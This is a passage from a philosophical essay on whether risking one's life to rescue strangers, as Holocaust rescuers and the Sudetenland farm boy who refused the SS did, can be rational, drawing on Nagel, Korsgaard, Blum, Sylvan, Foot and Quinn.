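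Smyth's answer draws on the philosophy of the body. A practised clarinettist does not have to think about where to put her fingers. People can absorb their society's values in the same way, until they respond to someone in danger without deliberating. One possible case is Tom Lee, a labourer who could not swim but pulled 32 people into his small boat when a steamer overturned on the Mississippi in 1925. He had never done anything like it, but a trained disposition can guide action in a new situation. On this account, we praise Lee for being someone who did not need to deliberate.

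Long campaigns need more thought. Virginia Durr spent decades fighting segregation in the American South and said that "there were no choices to make". Smyth thinks she deliberated about tactics while gradually discovering that she could not abandon the cause. This description also fits people who hid others for years.

Smyth's account has more trouble explaining heroism in Nazi Germany. Smyth thinks that people like Durr act on values their society already holds but has not fully put into practice, such as equal rights. Where a society's ethics are thoroughly corrupt, there may be no such values to act on, "and hence no heroism". Yet a Berliner who hid a Jewish colleague against the wishes of almost everyone around her seems, if anything, more heroic because of their opposition. One could reply that she drew on older values that some Germans still held, but we would still admire her if she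 had worked out alone that hiding her colleague was right.

Fruh accepts that rescuers may act from necessity, but he also treats what they do as a sacrifice. The introduction to his book begins with Arthur Caballero, a sixty-two-year-old who was fishing on the Kings River in California in June 2020 when the current carried off a seven-year-old girl he did not know. He went in fully clothed, pushed her towards calmer water and drowned. Fruh holds that such an act is heroic because it is a high-stakes sacrifice, and that the rescuer may deserve praise even if he could not have stayed on the bank. He also denies that we need to credit heroes with special virtues, since many of them show no sign of any. Williams tied practical necessity to character, so Fruh needs a notion of character that covers more than virtue. Williams's own notion already does, since it includes loyalties and projects.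 Fruh's account fits the rescuers better than Archer's because it allows both "I had no choice" and "it might have cost me my life" to be true.

### The persecutor who cannot do otherwise

A committed persecutor can also say he had no choice. A policeman might find a Jewish child in a cellar and stand to gain by looking away, because the parents have offered him a fortune and nobody would ever know. Yet he might feel unable to do it, because betraying his cause is unthinkable to him, he does not want to become a man who could betray it, and he would be ashamed to go home if he did. If feeling unable to do otherwise made an act reasonable, his refusal to spare the child would be as reasonable as Wallenberg's rescues.

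Monroe found that identity came before choice for the Nazis she interviewed as well as for rescuers, which suggests that the example is not far-fetched. Williams himself remarked that a moral incapacity may be a failing. Smyth distinguishes genuine inner necessity from compulsion that comes from political indoctrination, so some persecutors would not count as acting from genuine necessity. But people also acquire good values from parents and priests before they can assess them, so the distinction is hard to draw without first deciding which values are good.

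Frankfurt could criticise the policeman's love if it rested on a mistake about its object, and much of the hatred of Jews did rest on falsehoods about them. He could also criticise it if it conflicted with something the policeman loved more. But once all such errors were corrected, Frankfurt thought there was nothing further to get right. He accepted that what other people care about may require them to destroy what we love, and that there may be no convincing basis for calling either side "rationally defective". In that case, he thought, the two sides can only separate or "slug it out".

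Frankfurt might have called the policeman volitionally irrational, like the man who prefers the end of the world to a scratch. But he called that man irrational because the man is ready to make a choice that *we* could not bring ourselves to make. By that standard, a police battalion full of true believers might think the one who let the child go was mad.

Altshuler has a related objection to Williams. He imagines a man who cannot refuse his beloved anything and embezzles from an orphanage for her sake. A year later, the man has come to care about the orphans and is struggling to overcome his old devotion. If each necessity had authority while he felt it, then what has authority over him changes whenever his character does. Anyone who knows this can happen has reason to ask whether they should obey what now feels inescapable.

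The obvious reply is that the necessity must rest on good reasons. Archer notes that rescuers usually explained their "could not" by pointing to a fact, such as Germans shooting people in the street. He also says that Luther could presumably have rejected his writings if someone had shown him that they were wrong, but could not do so to save himself. Wallenberg's necessity seems to have been similar. If there had been no Jews left in Budapest to protect, he could have returned to Stockholm with a clear conscience, whereas a phobia persists after the danger is gone.

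This sensitivity to facts distinguishes the rescuer from the phobic but not yet from the policeman, who would let the child go at once if someone proved that she was not Jewish. The facts he responds to are not good reasons for holding her, but to say so we need a standard independent of his own commitments, because he is doing well by those.

Anyone who gives this reply therefore concedes a good deal to the rationalist. If the necessity needs good reasons behind it, then those reasons, not the necessity, make the rescue reasonable. A neighbour who hid a child after a night of doubt, and could easily have refused, had the same justification as one who never hesitated. And if the quality of a reason depended on what the agent cares about, the policeman's reasons would be good ones for him.

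It does not imply that a bystander who felt no such necessity was irrational. Williams need not change his mind either, because he could call the policeman monstrous without calling him irrational, as with the indifferent bystander. On this view, neither the rescuer nor the policeman is open to the charge of irrationality.

G. A. Cohen objected to Korsgaard's theory with the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and feels bound to do something hideous because the code demands it. Korsgaard accepted that he had a real obligation of a kind, but thought he had a deeper one to give up the role, since he could not go on endorsing it if he reflected fully. Her reply depends on her argument that people must value their own humanity in order to act, and must therefore value the humanity of others. But even if the policeman has to value his own humanity, he may not see why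 he must value the child's.

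## Arguments that a stranger's danger is a reason for anyone

A policeman who refuses to spare a Jewish child can value his own life without seeing any value in hers. To show that he is mistaken as well as cruel, a rationalist has to argue that the child's danger gives him a reason to spare her, whatever he cares about. The best-known attempt is Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), which begins with how people think about their own futures.

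### From one's own future to other people

Suppose a woman knows in October that she will be cold in January unless she gathers wood. In October she is warm, and January does not trouble her. If her reasons depend on what she wants now, she may have no reason to gather any. On Nagel's view she has a reason all the same, because the cold will be as real when it comes as it would be today. He thought something similar was true of other people's pain. His argument is intricate, but its main steps are these:

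1. If I am in pain, I have a reason to stop it.
2. I last through time, and my life next winter will be as real as my life now.
3. So the pain I would feel next winter gives me a reason to prevent it now, even if I do not now care about it.
4. I am also one person among many, and the others are as real as I am.
5. I can therefore think about my own pain impersonally, as the pain of some person or other, leaving out the fact that the person is me.
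6. If I no longer see any reason to stop the pain when I think of it this way, I am treating myself as real in a way that other people are not.
7. If I do still see a reason, I must see the same reason in anyone else's pain.
8. So anyone's pain gives a reason to anyone who could prevent it.

A solipsist believes that only he exists. Nagel called the attitude in step 6 "practical solipsism". *Nagel's Internalism* explains that a practical solipsist accepts a justification for acting when he thinks "I am in pain", but no longer accepts it when he thinks of himself impersonally.

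If the argument works, a fugitive's danger gives everyone some reason to help, but the argument does not settle how much that reason weighs against one's own life. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes a passage in which Nagel's altruism includes "mundane considerateness which costs us nothing", such as telling someone that there is a wasp on his hamburger.

Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, gives a more everyday version of the argument. When someone torments a stranger, we ask him how he would like it if somebody did that to him. He would dislike it, but he would also resent it, and to resent it is to think that his own tormentor has a reason to stop. That tormentor would not know him, so the reason could not depend on who he is. He therefore already believes that a person's pain is a reason for strangers.

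Refusing to hide someone is different from tormenting him. A fugitive in occupied Poland who knew the penalty for hiding him might not resent a neighbour who sent him away, but he would probably expect the neighbour to hesitate, or at least to be sorry. If the neighbour showed neither hesitation nor regret, the fugitive would think the man had failed to see a reason to help, which is all Nagel's argument requires.

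### Whether Nagel assumes what he has to prove

An egoist can accept that other people are entirely real and still reject Nagel's conclusion. He can say that every person has a reason to end his or her own pain. This principle applies to everyone equally, and he can accept it without knowing which person he is. He agrees that a woman hiding in a cellar has every reason to stay alive, and denies only that her reason is also a reason for him.

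Korsgaard compares two principles with nearly the same wording. The egoist accepts only the first, "There is a reason for any agent to promote her own happiness," which gives each person a separate goal. Nagel needs the second, "There is a reason for any agent to promote any person's happiness," which gives everyone the same goal. He seems to have assumed this principle already when he claims that a reason must keep its force for someone who has left out the fact that the pain is their own.

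Nicholas Sturgeon published a detailed attack on the argument in 1974, and Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, reports that Nagel abandoned it as a result. Nagel later decided that some reasons belong only to the person who has them. According to Korsgaard, his example was that someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro may have a good reason to climb it without anyone else having a reason to help. Nagel also thought that parents could have special reasons to care for their own children. But he did not think that reasons to relieve pain belong only to the sufferer, and still wrote that "suffering is a bad thing, period, and not just for the sufferer." So he still believed in the kind of reason a rescuer acts on after he gave up his first argument for it.

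Thomas tries to repair the argument by imagining an impersonal being that knows every fact about two people, A and B, including what it is like to be each of them, and that controls what both of them do. This being would have no reason to favour A. Thomas concludes that if it then jumped into A's mind, it would learn nothing that could give it a reason to start favouring A. The thought "I am A" may seem like important new knowledge, but the being already knew that A feels like A.

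The egoist replies here too that A had a reason all along, which the impersonal being lacked because it was not A, and not that A gained a reason from new information. Thomas also points out that having no reason to favour anyone is different from having a reason to help everyone equally. This is a problem for the argument, because a being with no reason to favour A might have no reason to help either of them. To rule this out, we have to start from the conviction that at least one person's pain matters, and each of us is surest that our own does.

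A simpler reply to the egoist starts from why one's own pain matters. Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, finds that all but one of several arguments in Nagel's work "fail utterly". The exception is an argument from introspection. When I am in pain, I seem to have a reason to end it that doesn't depend on the pain being mine. The pain seems bad because of how it feels. If so, the same feeling in someone else should be bad for the same reason.

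Rachels thinks this gives some grounds for rejecting egoism, which seems about right. It cannot be conclusive, because I can introspect only my own pains, so I can never compare one of them with an exactly similar pain of someone else's. But the egoist has to say that his pain is worth stopping because it is his, and few people would say that about a burn. He also has to accept that if he were ever on the run himself, his danger would give nobody else a reason to let him in. He could offer people money, or hope that they were soft-hearted, but he could not think that they were overlooking anything if they sent him away. An egoist can accept all this without contradicting himself, but it counts heavily against his view.

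Korsgaard defends a different account of shared reasons. She prefers the view that people create shared values by taking up one another's ends to the view that value exists independently of people. On her view, the fugitive's death would be bad for everyone because it would be bad for him. If value exists independently of people, one can add up the value of the eight lives in the De Luigis' basement and say that saving all eight is worth eight times as much as saving one. Korsgaard thinks it more natural, on her own view, to deny that such a sum is good for anyone. Each of the eight would still have a claim on the De Luigis, but the couple would have no total to maximize.

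Korsgaard's view also makes it less obvious that a stranger's danger is a reason for everybody. Friendships and local communities create claims too, and she asks why everyone must share a value if values arise from relations between people. The fugitive who knocks and asks for help has at least begun a relation with the householder. It is harder to say what relation he has with people in the next town who have never heard of him, unless common humanity is enough.

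### Whether the rule about means can stand alone

Kantians can also challenge someone who thinks that reason does not require us to care about other people's pain. Most such people still accept that one ought to take the means to one's ends. Jean Hampton had already pointed out that this rule is itself a norm that does not depend on desire. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, goes further, arguing that the rule binds people only if reason also requires them to have certain ends.

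Take a woman who has decided to bring food to a man hiding in the woods. One freezing night she stays in bed, and he goes hungry. Applied to her, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A rule can guide people only if it is possible for them to break it.
2. Suppose that a person's end is simply whatever she wants most at the time. Then the woman has not broken the rule about means, because that night she wanted to be warm, and staying in bed was a good way to be warm.
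3. So if she did break the rule, feeding the man must still have been her end, even though she wanted something else more.
4. It could still be her end only if she thought she ought to pursue it, and not merely because she had wanted to the day before.
5. So the rule about means can bind her only if there are also standards for which ends she should have.

The obvious objection is that people can pursue an end well or badly without thinking they ought to pursue it. Suppose an informer despises what he is doing but means to denounce a family before the police station closes. If he knows that he must leave by five and sits at home until six, he seems to have failed by his own standards. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, wants a theory of practical reason to explain the cleverness people can show in pursuing things they do not value. *The Self-Sufficiency of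 Instrumental Reason* also defends a less demanding view, on which someone has an instrumental reason to do whatever would help her get something she wants.

A Kantian can reply that the informer lacks skill or resolve, like a clumsy burglar, but that it doesn't follow that he ought to have left by five. He could have corrected himself just as well by dropping the plan, which would have been better in every other way. This reply seems fair, since calling someone a competent informer is not the same as saying that he has reason to inform.

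A Humean would do better to accept the connection and draw the opposite conclusion. If required means depend on required ends, and no ends are required, then no means are required either. *Against All Reason?* argues roughly this way. It grants that once we accept one rational norm that does not depend on desire, we have no principled reason to exclude others. But it argues that every version of the instrumental norm fails, because none is both reasonable to expect people to follow and possible for them to violate. It then explains people's reasons to take the means to their ends by their desires alone.

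Korsgaard's argument cannot refute someone who denies that reason requires people to take the means to their ends. But that person can no longer criticise the rescuer, because if reason does not require even that, a couple who risk their lives for a stranger violate no requirement of reason, however little they gain. The argument is therefore most effective against people who call rescue irrational because it is a bad means to the rescuer's ends, and who also insist that reason cannot judge ends.

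Korsgaard's argument that some ends are required does less to establish that a stranger's danger is a reason, since those ends might include only the agent's own survival. She needs her further argument that people must value their own humanity, and therefore everyone's. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* traces one route to that conclusion, starting from the claim that all agents represent their ends as objectively good. The policeman could accept that claim, since he sees his own ends that way, and still deny that the child's ends are objectively good. *The normative source of Kantian hypothetical imperatives* objects more generally that Korsgaard's reading of Kant confuses the norms of instrumental reasoning with those of moral reasoning.

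### Acting for someone's sake

Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, takes a more radical view than Korsgaard, who looks for something to support the instrumental principle. Sylvan thinks we can do without the principle. When people seem to be choosing means, Sylvan argues, they are usually doing part of what they set out to do or putting themselves in a position to do it. Someone who lays toy blocks is already building the toy house, and buying the blocks put her in a position to start. In the same way, a woman who carries soup down to the cellar is already looking after the man she is hiding there, and clearing out the cellar beforehand put her in a position to do so.

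On this account, these activities are united by her doing them for the sake of something she values. Doing something for a person's sake is not always the same as doing it to bring something about. Sylvan's example is knocking before entering someone's room. Knocking is what it takes to respect the other person's privacy on that occasion, not a means of increasing the amount of respected privacy in the world.

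Sylvan also thinks it is alienating to treat our own actions merely as means. Someone who eats each bite of a sandwich only to finish it misses the enjoyment of eating it. This suggests why a rescuer might find meaning in years of tedious work. If she carries the soup for the man's sake, the chore shares in the value she sees in him.

The proposal is less persuasive for actions such as buying forged papers, which most people would call a means. Sylvan can call the purchase a precondition of protecting the man, but the papers have to pass inspection under either description, so part of the disagreement with ordinary instrumental reasoning looks verbal.

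Sylvan does not claim to have shown that everyone must care about strangers, and suspects that moral requirements do not follow from the structure of practical reason alone. Sylvan also accepts that someone can act rationally on values that are open to conclusive objections. For example, a policeman who hunts a child for the sake of racial purity may be as rational as the rescuer.

If so, the rationalist should probably stop trying to show that the policeman is incoherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realists believe that some things really are reasons for us to act, and that they were so before we began to deliberate and whatever we conclude. A realist can say that the child's danger is a reason to spare her and that the policeman is wrong to deny it, even if his thinking is consistent. A sceptic will call this mere assertion. The realist can answer that the egoist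 has no proof that his own pain is a reason for him either, and that everyone has to start from some judgements of this kind.

### What rescue resists

Nagel's argument gives the same reason for hiding a man from the police as for pulling him out of a river, namely that he will otherwise suffer or die. Lawrence Blum, in a chapter of *Embracing the Other* (Oliner, Oliner and colleagues, 1992), argues that rescuing people from persecution also has a value beyond the lives it saves. The argument starts from what people admire:

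1. People admire rescuers almost without reservation, even those who endangered their own families to save one person.
2. They are less sure about similar risks in other settings. If a parent in a burning building endangers herself and her two children to save someone else, some people will call her foolhardy.
3. So people must see something more in rescue than the saving of a life.
4. Someone who hides a Jew from the Nazis also resists an evil. She refuses to let the persecution succeed against this person, and she affirms that people are equal whatever their race or religion.
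5. If resisting such an evil is worthwhile, it is a further reason to help.

The comparison with the burning building is realistic. Blum notes that 84 per cent of the Oliners' rescuers lived with other people, and 27 per cent with children aged ten or younger. About three-quarters of the rescuers spoke of the needs of the person they had helped. According to Blum, many also objected to the persecution itself, saying, for example, that it was wrong to punish the innocent. One survivor remembered his rescuer saying, "I decided to fight the Germans by saving those persecuted by them." But Blum does not mean that every rescuer set out to resist, or that a persecuted person's life is worth more than a drowning person's.

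Blum distinguishes resistance from hatred, which involves a desire for revenge and has no moral worth of its own. In another chapter of the same book, Krzysztof Konarzewski reports that only 17 per cent of rescuers gave hatred of the invaders as a motive, compared with 37 per cent of people in the underground. Blum adds that each rescue helped preserve the Jews as a people, though few rescuers seem to have thought of it that way.

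One objection is that admiration is poor evidence of reasons. We know how the war ended, and Blum concedes that we admire rescuers in hindsight. Some people may also admire sacrifice for its own sake. When Sister Wanda Garczyńska's convent met to decide whether to go on sheltering Jews, she reminded the other nuns that Christ had given his life for others. As one of them remembered it, she did not mention resisting persecution.

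A more serious objection is that resisting persecution matters only because persecution harms people. Someone who sees no reason to care about a stranger's death will see no reason to resist the people who want to kill him. Blum more or less accepts this, since he thinks recognising what is evil about Nazism already involves caring about its victims. So his argument cannot replace Nagel's or Korsgaard's. But if people already accept that a stranger's danger is a reason to act, it can show them that more may be at stake in rescue than the number of lives.

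In the invented example of the couple and the fugitive, hiding him leads to more deaths on average than it prevents once the chance of discovery reaches 0.3. If only lives counted, and each counted equally, the couple should then turn him away. On Blum's view, they would still have a reason to hide him, because turning him away would let the persecutors have their way unopposed. It is hard to say how much weight this reason should have, and it seems wrong to give it very much when the couple's children would also be in danger.

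### The compromised hiding place

If an act of rescue has value apart from its result, one might think the result does not matter. Suppose a woman with a hidden room behind her kitchen learns that the police are watching the house. If she takes anyone in, they will arrest and kill them both. A man who does not know this comes to the door and asks her to hide him. If she sends him away, he has a small chance of reaching the woods.

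Someone who was value-rational in Weber's purest sense would be indifferent to the prospects of success. If she believed that one must never turn away a hunted person, she would let him in even if this delivered him to the police. Few people would call that an admirable rescue that happened to fail, because she knew what would happen.

She wrongly assumes that a reason that does not depend on what she wants cannot depend on what will happen either. The reason to hide the man was that he would otherwise be killed. This is true whether or not she cares about him, so the reason is non-instrumental. But it is a reason to keep him alive, so it supports hiding him only where hiding would help. In this house, the same fact is a reason not to let him in. She should warn him at once and give him a coat, or the name of a priest who might help.

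Sylvan's account supports the same verdict. If she is acting for the man's sake, she has to ask what protecting him requires tonight, just as someone who respects another person's privacy has to ask whether to knock. If she leads him into a trap, she is acting for the sake of her rule, or perhaps her own moral purity. She might see this as resisting persecution, but it only spares the police from having to search the woods for him.

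This also explains why rescuers who thought they had no choice about helping could still be so careful. The De Luigis needed good forged papers because the Stroms' lives mattered, and unconvincing ones would not have protected them. The more seriously someone takes a reason of this kind, the more she should care whether her plan will work.

The case is different if the man will die that night wherever he goes, because turning him away would not save him. If he knows this and asks to come in anyway, she has some reason to let him, since he could be warm for a few hours and would not have to die alone. Taking him in might also be worthwhile as an act of defiance. These reasons do not depend on his survival, but they do depend on her act achieving something else, even if only company for him. It is much less clear whether they could justify giving up her own life.

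Oddly, the woman who springs the trap can be easier to defend on the aim-based theory than on a rationalist one. Suppose the invented couple know that the police are watching their house. If they turn the man away, he has a 0.1 chance of surviving and they are safe. If they take him in, all three will die. Let *w* again be the weight they give his life when each of their own counts as 1, and *v* the value they place on not shutting the door on him. Letting him in serves their aims better if *v* is more than 2 + 0.1 × *w*. If they value his life as much as their own, *v* has to be more than 2.1, which means they care more about not shutting the door than about both their lives together. That would be a very strange preference, but on the aim-based theory a preference isn't unreasonable just because it is strange. A rationalist can say that the couple have misunderstood why one opens the door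 to a man in danger.

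## Foot and Quinn: correcting the theory of rationality by moral judgement

Nagel and Korsgaard both tried to argue from claims about reason to conclusions about how to treat other people. Philippa Foot worked on the same problem throughout her career and eventually decided that this order of argument was wrong. In her last published essay, *Rationality and Goodness* (2004), she held that if a theory of rationality implies that a plainly good act is irrational, the theory is at fault. She took the idea from her friend Warren Quinn, a philosopher at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had died young.

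### The farm boy from the Sudetenland

On 3 February 1944 a young man wrote to tell his parents that he was under sentence of death. He and a companion, Gustave G., had refused to join the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps. He wrote that they "would rather die than stain our consciences", and added, "I know what the SS have to do." Foot found the letter in the same collection from which she took the Letter-Writers. The collection identifies him only as a farm boy from the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking region that Germany had taken from Czechoslovakia in 1938.

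The farm boy was not a rescuer, because he only refused to join the SS and, as far as the letter shows, saved nobody, since the SS could always recruit someone else. In one way this makes his choice harder to defend than a rescue. The invented couple who hide a fugitive can weigh the fugitive's better chance of surviving against their own danger, but the farm boy faced certain death with no such gain. In another way his choice is easier to defend, because joining would have made him a party to murder, whereas a couple who turn a fugitive away kill nobody. Like the rescuers, though, he accepted mortal danger with nothing to gain for himself, so anyone whose theory counts such choices as irrational has to explain what he did wrong.

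Foot thought the aim-based theory could not count his choice as rational. The obvious defence of the theory is that he said he would rather die. She replied that this either makes every choice automatically rational, which is the triviality problem again, or assumes that he had stopped wanting to live and no longer feared the gallows.

This is too quick. On the aim-based theory, the farm boy could have been terrified of hanging and still have cared more about keeping out of the SS, and his letter is some evidence that he did. The theory has more trouble with an imaginary recruit from the next village who knew just as much about the SS and disliked what he knew, but wanted above all to live. It implies that this recruit was rationally required to sign up, and that it would have been a mistake for him to follow the farm boy's example.

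Under the self-interest theory, we can count the harm that joining would have done to the farm boy. He might have suffered terrible remorse and lost his capacity for innocent pleasures. Foot accepted that such harms were real, but she thought that relying on them was special pleading, because it assumed in advance that they would always be large enough, and sometimes they are not. *Rationality and the Human Good* (Quinn, 1992) repeats Foot's example of Gustav Wagner, the deputy commander of a death camp, who was 68 when the authorities caught him. Wagner reportedly said, "I thoroughly enjoyed Brazil, and I didn't think about the past." He may have been boasting, but it would be rash to assume that nobody in his position could have said it truthfully.

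### Quinn's argument

Quinn distinguished reason, the capacity that people use to decide what to do and how to live, from rationality, which is the excellence of that capacity. Foot's version of his argument runs roughly like this:

1. People think of practical rationality as a kind of master virtue. If an act really is irrational, they take that to settle that they should not do it.
2. The aim-based theory puts all desires on the same footing, whatever they are for. The self-interest theory describes a person's good in morally neutral terms.
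3. So both theories will sometimes permit disgraceful acts or even require them, as the aim-based theory requires the recruit to join the SS.
4. If practical rationality could require disgraceful acts, it would not deserve to be the master virtue.
5. So neither theory describes practical rationality correctly.

Foot told Voorhoeve that philosophers had taken for granted that morality must pass the test of rationality, when in fact "rationality must pass the test of morality".

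Quinn thought that most aim-based theorists did claim this much authority for their theory, though they might deny it. Richard Jeffrey, for example, presented his theory of rational choice as a theory of how desirable each choice is, and it is hard to see what could matter more to someone making a decision. Leonard Savage was more careful, putting "rational" in quotation marks and leaving readers to judge whether they would try to follow his rules. The argument does not apply to Hume because, as Quinn reads him, he denied that practical rationality exists.

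A self-interest theorist will probably object to step 4. He can agree that joining the SS was disgraceful and still think it was rational, so he will see the step as a flat denial of his theory. Foot's best reply is that we already correct theories of rationality in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she pointed out that we call it foolish to ruin one's future for a trivial and passing desire. If this isn't foolish according to a theory based only on present desires, we keep the judgement and change the theory. The self-interest theorist argues this way against the aim-based theory, so he cannot object to the method when Foot uses it against him.

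The method can persuade only people who are more confident about the farm boy than about the theory. Foot was writing for them. She had in mind someone who is attached to morality but worries whether there is reason to act on it "in the tight corner", when desire and self-interest both favour doing wrong. She was not trying to convert Thrasymachus, the character in Plato's *Republic* who dismisses justice as silly good nature.

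Quinn also considered whether shameful gains make a life more worth living. He thought many people would agree that stealing a car and enjoying it does not make the thief's life more worth living. Some philosophers, notably James Griffin, found this view particularly hard to believe when the shameful deed saves the person's life. A thief can return the car, but a man who saved his life by joining the SS may have no acceptable way to give that life up. Quinn said most of us think that sincere regret, good works and the passage of time can make such a life worth having again. If so, the recruit might do better for himself by joining and repenting later than by letting the Nazis hang him. Anyone defending the farm boy should therefore rely on the argument about the master virtue, which does not depend on whose life went better.

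### When moral reasons lose

Foot warned against confusing this argument with the old idea that moral considerations are always overriding. By a moral consideration she meant a fact, such as that someone has made a promise, that a statement is a lie or that an act would seriously help or harm someone. Each is a reason, but other reasons can outweigh it. A soldier in enemy hands may lie to save himself. Someone may break a trivial promise when she unexpectedly gets the chance to do something she has wanted for years. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot wrote that "it is not always rational to give help where it is needed", and she also thought family and friendship gave people reasons of their own.

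So a moral consideration against an act does not by itself show that the act is shameful. One has to weigh everything that bears on the act, including the danger to the agent. A householder who sends a fugitive away because soldiers are searching the street may have done nothing shameful, even though the danger to him was a strong reason to let him in.

If an act counts as shameful only after one has weighed everything, Quinn's conclusion that it is also irrational is less surprising than it sounds. The disagreement with the two theories is about what to weigh. For Foot, the people whom the SS murdered count for their own sake. On the aim-based theory, they count only if the recruit cares about them, and on the self-interest theory, only if their deaths would make his own life worse.

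### Foot's changes of mind

Foot held three different views about whether reason supports morality. In "Moral Beliefs", published in the late 1950s, she argued that everyone has reason to be just because justice benefits the just person. She compared the virtues to sound limbs, which people need whatever they want. People need the virtues too, because they live among others who can help or obstruct them. She knew that a just act could seriously harm the person who did it, but she thought the important question was whether being a just person was beneficial in general. Schmidtz's defence of altruism has a similar structure and the same difficulty, since the farm boy had to decide what to do on one terrible occasion.

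The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philippa Foot* reports that Gavin Lawrence was puzzled about why Foot gave up this view. She cited the sacrifices that justice can demand, but her early article had already addressed them by appealing to the general benefits of being just, and she never explained why that answer was inadequate.

Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) went to the other extreme. Kant had distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do given something they want or need, from categorical ones, which apply whatever they want. Most philosophers thought moral rules were obviously categorical. Foot pointed out that rules of etiquette and club rules also apply to people who do not care about them. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not take it back on learning that the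 member is resigning tomorrow, yet the member may have no reason to obey. So the fact that morality applies to everyone does not show that everyone has a reason to follow it. Someone who rejects morality, Foot wrote, "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency", and he is not irrational unless he defeats his own purposes or damages his own interests.

On this view, the farm boy had a reason to refuse if he cared about the people the SS murdered, or about justice. Foot did not think this made morality fragile. She suggested that people might think of themselves as volunteers banded together to fight for liberty and justice. She observed that the people of Leningrad did not seem troubled during the siege by the thought that only a loyalty they happened to share stood between them and the Germans. This is an attractive picture of rescuers, since nobody had conscripted them. But the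 view also implies that the recruit who cared only about himself had no reason to refuse.

By the time of *Natural Goodness*, Foot had stopped comparing morality with etiquette. When the farm boy told himself, in effect, that he should not join the SS because of the terrible things they did, he meant that he had reason to refuse, not just that a rule forbade it. Foot thought that "should" had its ordinary meaning here. She now needed to explain how he could have such a reason regardless of what he wanted.

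Foot looked for the explanation in how we judge other living things. An owl needs good night vision, so an owl that cannot see in the dark is defective. A blue tit without its patch of blue is only unusual, because nothing in its life depends on the patch. In each case, the standard comes from what members of the species need for their way of life. Human beings need to be able to rely on one another's promises, and they need others to respect their lives and sometimes to help them. They also act for reasons, which owls do not. Foot therefore thought that a man who sees no reason to keep a promise or spare a life has a defect in his will, much as the owl has a defect in its eyes.

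Acting well as a human being thus sets the standard for practical rationality. To act rationally is to respond to reasons as a person without such defects would. The farm boy did this when he refused to save himself by joining in murder. Foot thought that choosing to remain childless was no defect and that justice might require people to lay down their lives, so on her account rational people do not always do what helps them to survive or have children.

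### Whether Foot has redefined "rational"

Many people will suspect that Foot has defended the farm boy by changing the meaning of a word. Voorhoeve raised this with her by asking what good it did to call the "cool calculating man" irrational when he cares nothing for morality and never will. Foot admitted that "irrational" might not be exactly the right word, but insisted that the man was defective because he was failing to recognise and act on a reason.

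Decision theorists are entitled to use "rational" for the efficient and consistent pursuit of one's own aims. The calculating man may be perfectly rational in that sense, and Quinn's argument doesn't show otherwise. But we can then infer very little about what anyone should do from whether an act is rational. Suppose the farm boy did want to live more than he wanted to stay out of the SS, and refused anyway. His choice would be irrational in this sense, but it would not follow that he should have joined. The same is true of rescuers. People who call rescue admirable but irrational usually mean that something was wrong with the decision, and they can say that only if "rational" has the authority Quinn describes in step 1.

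The dispute is about more than a word, since it remains when we drop the word and ask whether the farm boy made a mistake in choosing to die. A self-interest theorist has to say that he did, at least if he could have lived contentedly afterwards. Foot says that he did not, and no definition will settle that disagreement.

Foot tried out a further argument on Voorhoeve, about a young smoker who does not care that he may get lung cancer in twenty years. Voorhoeve was inclined to say that the smoker was failing to recognise something he should, even if his attitudes were consistent. Foot asked where that "should" came from. It cannot come from what the smoker cares about, because he does not care about his health at forty. But if people can have reasons that do not depend on what they care about, she said, it is very hard to explain why prudence should be part of practical rationality while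 justice and charity are not.

An aim-based theorist can escape this argument by denying that the smoker is irrational. Few people will want to follow him, but his position is consistent. A self-interest theorist has to answer the argument, and will probably say that the smoker himself will get cancer, whereas the recruit's victims are other people. That difference is real, but Nagel's discussion of egoism showed how hard it is to say why it should matter so much. Foot's own view was vulnerable to this argument in 1972, when she thought that everyone had reason to look after their own interests whatever they wanted, but that moral reasons depended on desire.

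A more worrying objection to Quinn's method is that a committed Nazi could use the same argument. He thinks it shameful to let a Jewish child go, so he could reject any theory of rationality that permitted it. Foot would answer that the argument applies only to acts that really are shameful. This is surely right, but we cannot learn from the argument which acts those are. The point mattered a great deal to Foot, who told Voorhoeve that news of the concentration camps had turned her towards moral philosophy in 1945. According to the theories then influential, moral judgements expressed attitudes. She thought that anyone who accepted these theories could not mean anything substantial by telling a Nazi he was wrong, and she intended her account of natural goodness to show that one could.

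### Why care about being a good human being?

In *Morality and Virtue*, Copp and Sobel (2004) doubt that natural goodness can determine what people ought to do. They take up Gary Watson's question of why someone should especially care about being a good human being, even if a good human being does a certain thing. People are also mammals, sentient beings and rational agents, and it is not obvious why their species should be the kind that matters here. A simpler version of the worry is that something can be defective and still be as it should be. We would be glad, for example, if all the land mines in a field were defective.

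Hlobil and Nieswandt, in *Foot without Achilles' Heel*, reply that Foot never told anyone to aim at being a good human being. They distinguish the reasons for an act from the explanation of why they are reasons. When a woman hides a man, her reason is that the police will kill him if she does not. What human beings need from one another explains why his danger is a reason for her, but is not an extra reason she has to consider. Similarly, someone who knows that the patrol comes at nine on Tuesdays, and that today is Tuesday, can conclude that it will come at nine without being able to prove that such inferences are valid.

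If the woman knows that the man's danger is a conclusive reason to hide him and still asks why she should, Hlobil and Nieswandt are not sure what she is asking. Any further reason they gave her would invite the same question, so at some point she has to act on a reason.

This answers Watson's question well when it is read as a question about motive. It also fits what many rescuers said, since they usually talked about the person in danger rather than about how a proper human being behaves.

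The harder question is why we should accept that human nature determines what counts as a reason. Hlobil and Nieswandt think that facts about human life can explain this even if nobody could work out the explanation by reflection alone. But they also accept that we cannot pick out flourishing human beings without already knowing something about good practical reasoning, and they think people acquire this knowledge through their upbringing. So if the policeman who will not spare a Jewish child was brought up to believe that human beings flourish by serving their race, he will describe human nature accordingly.

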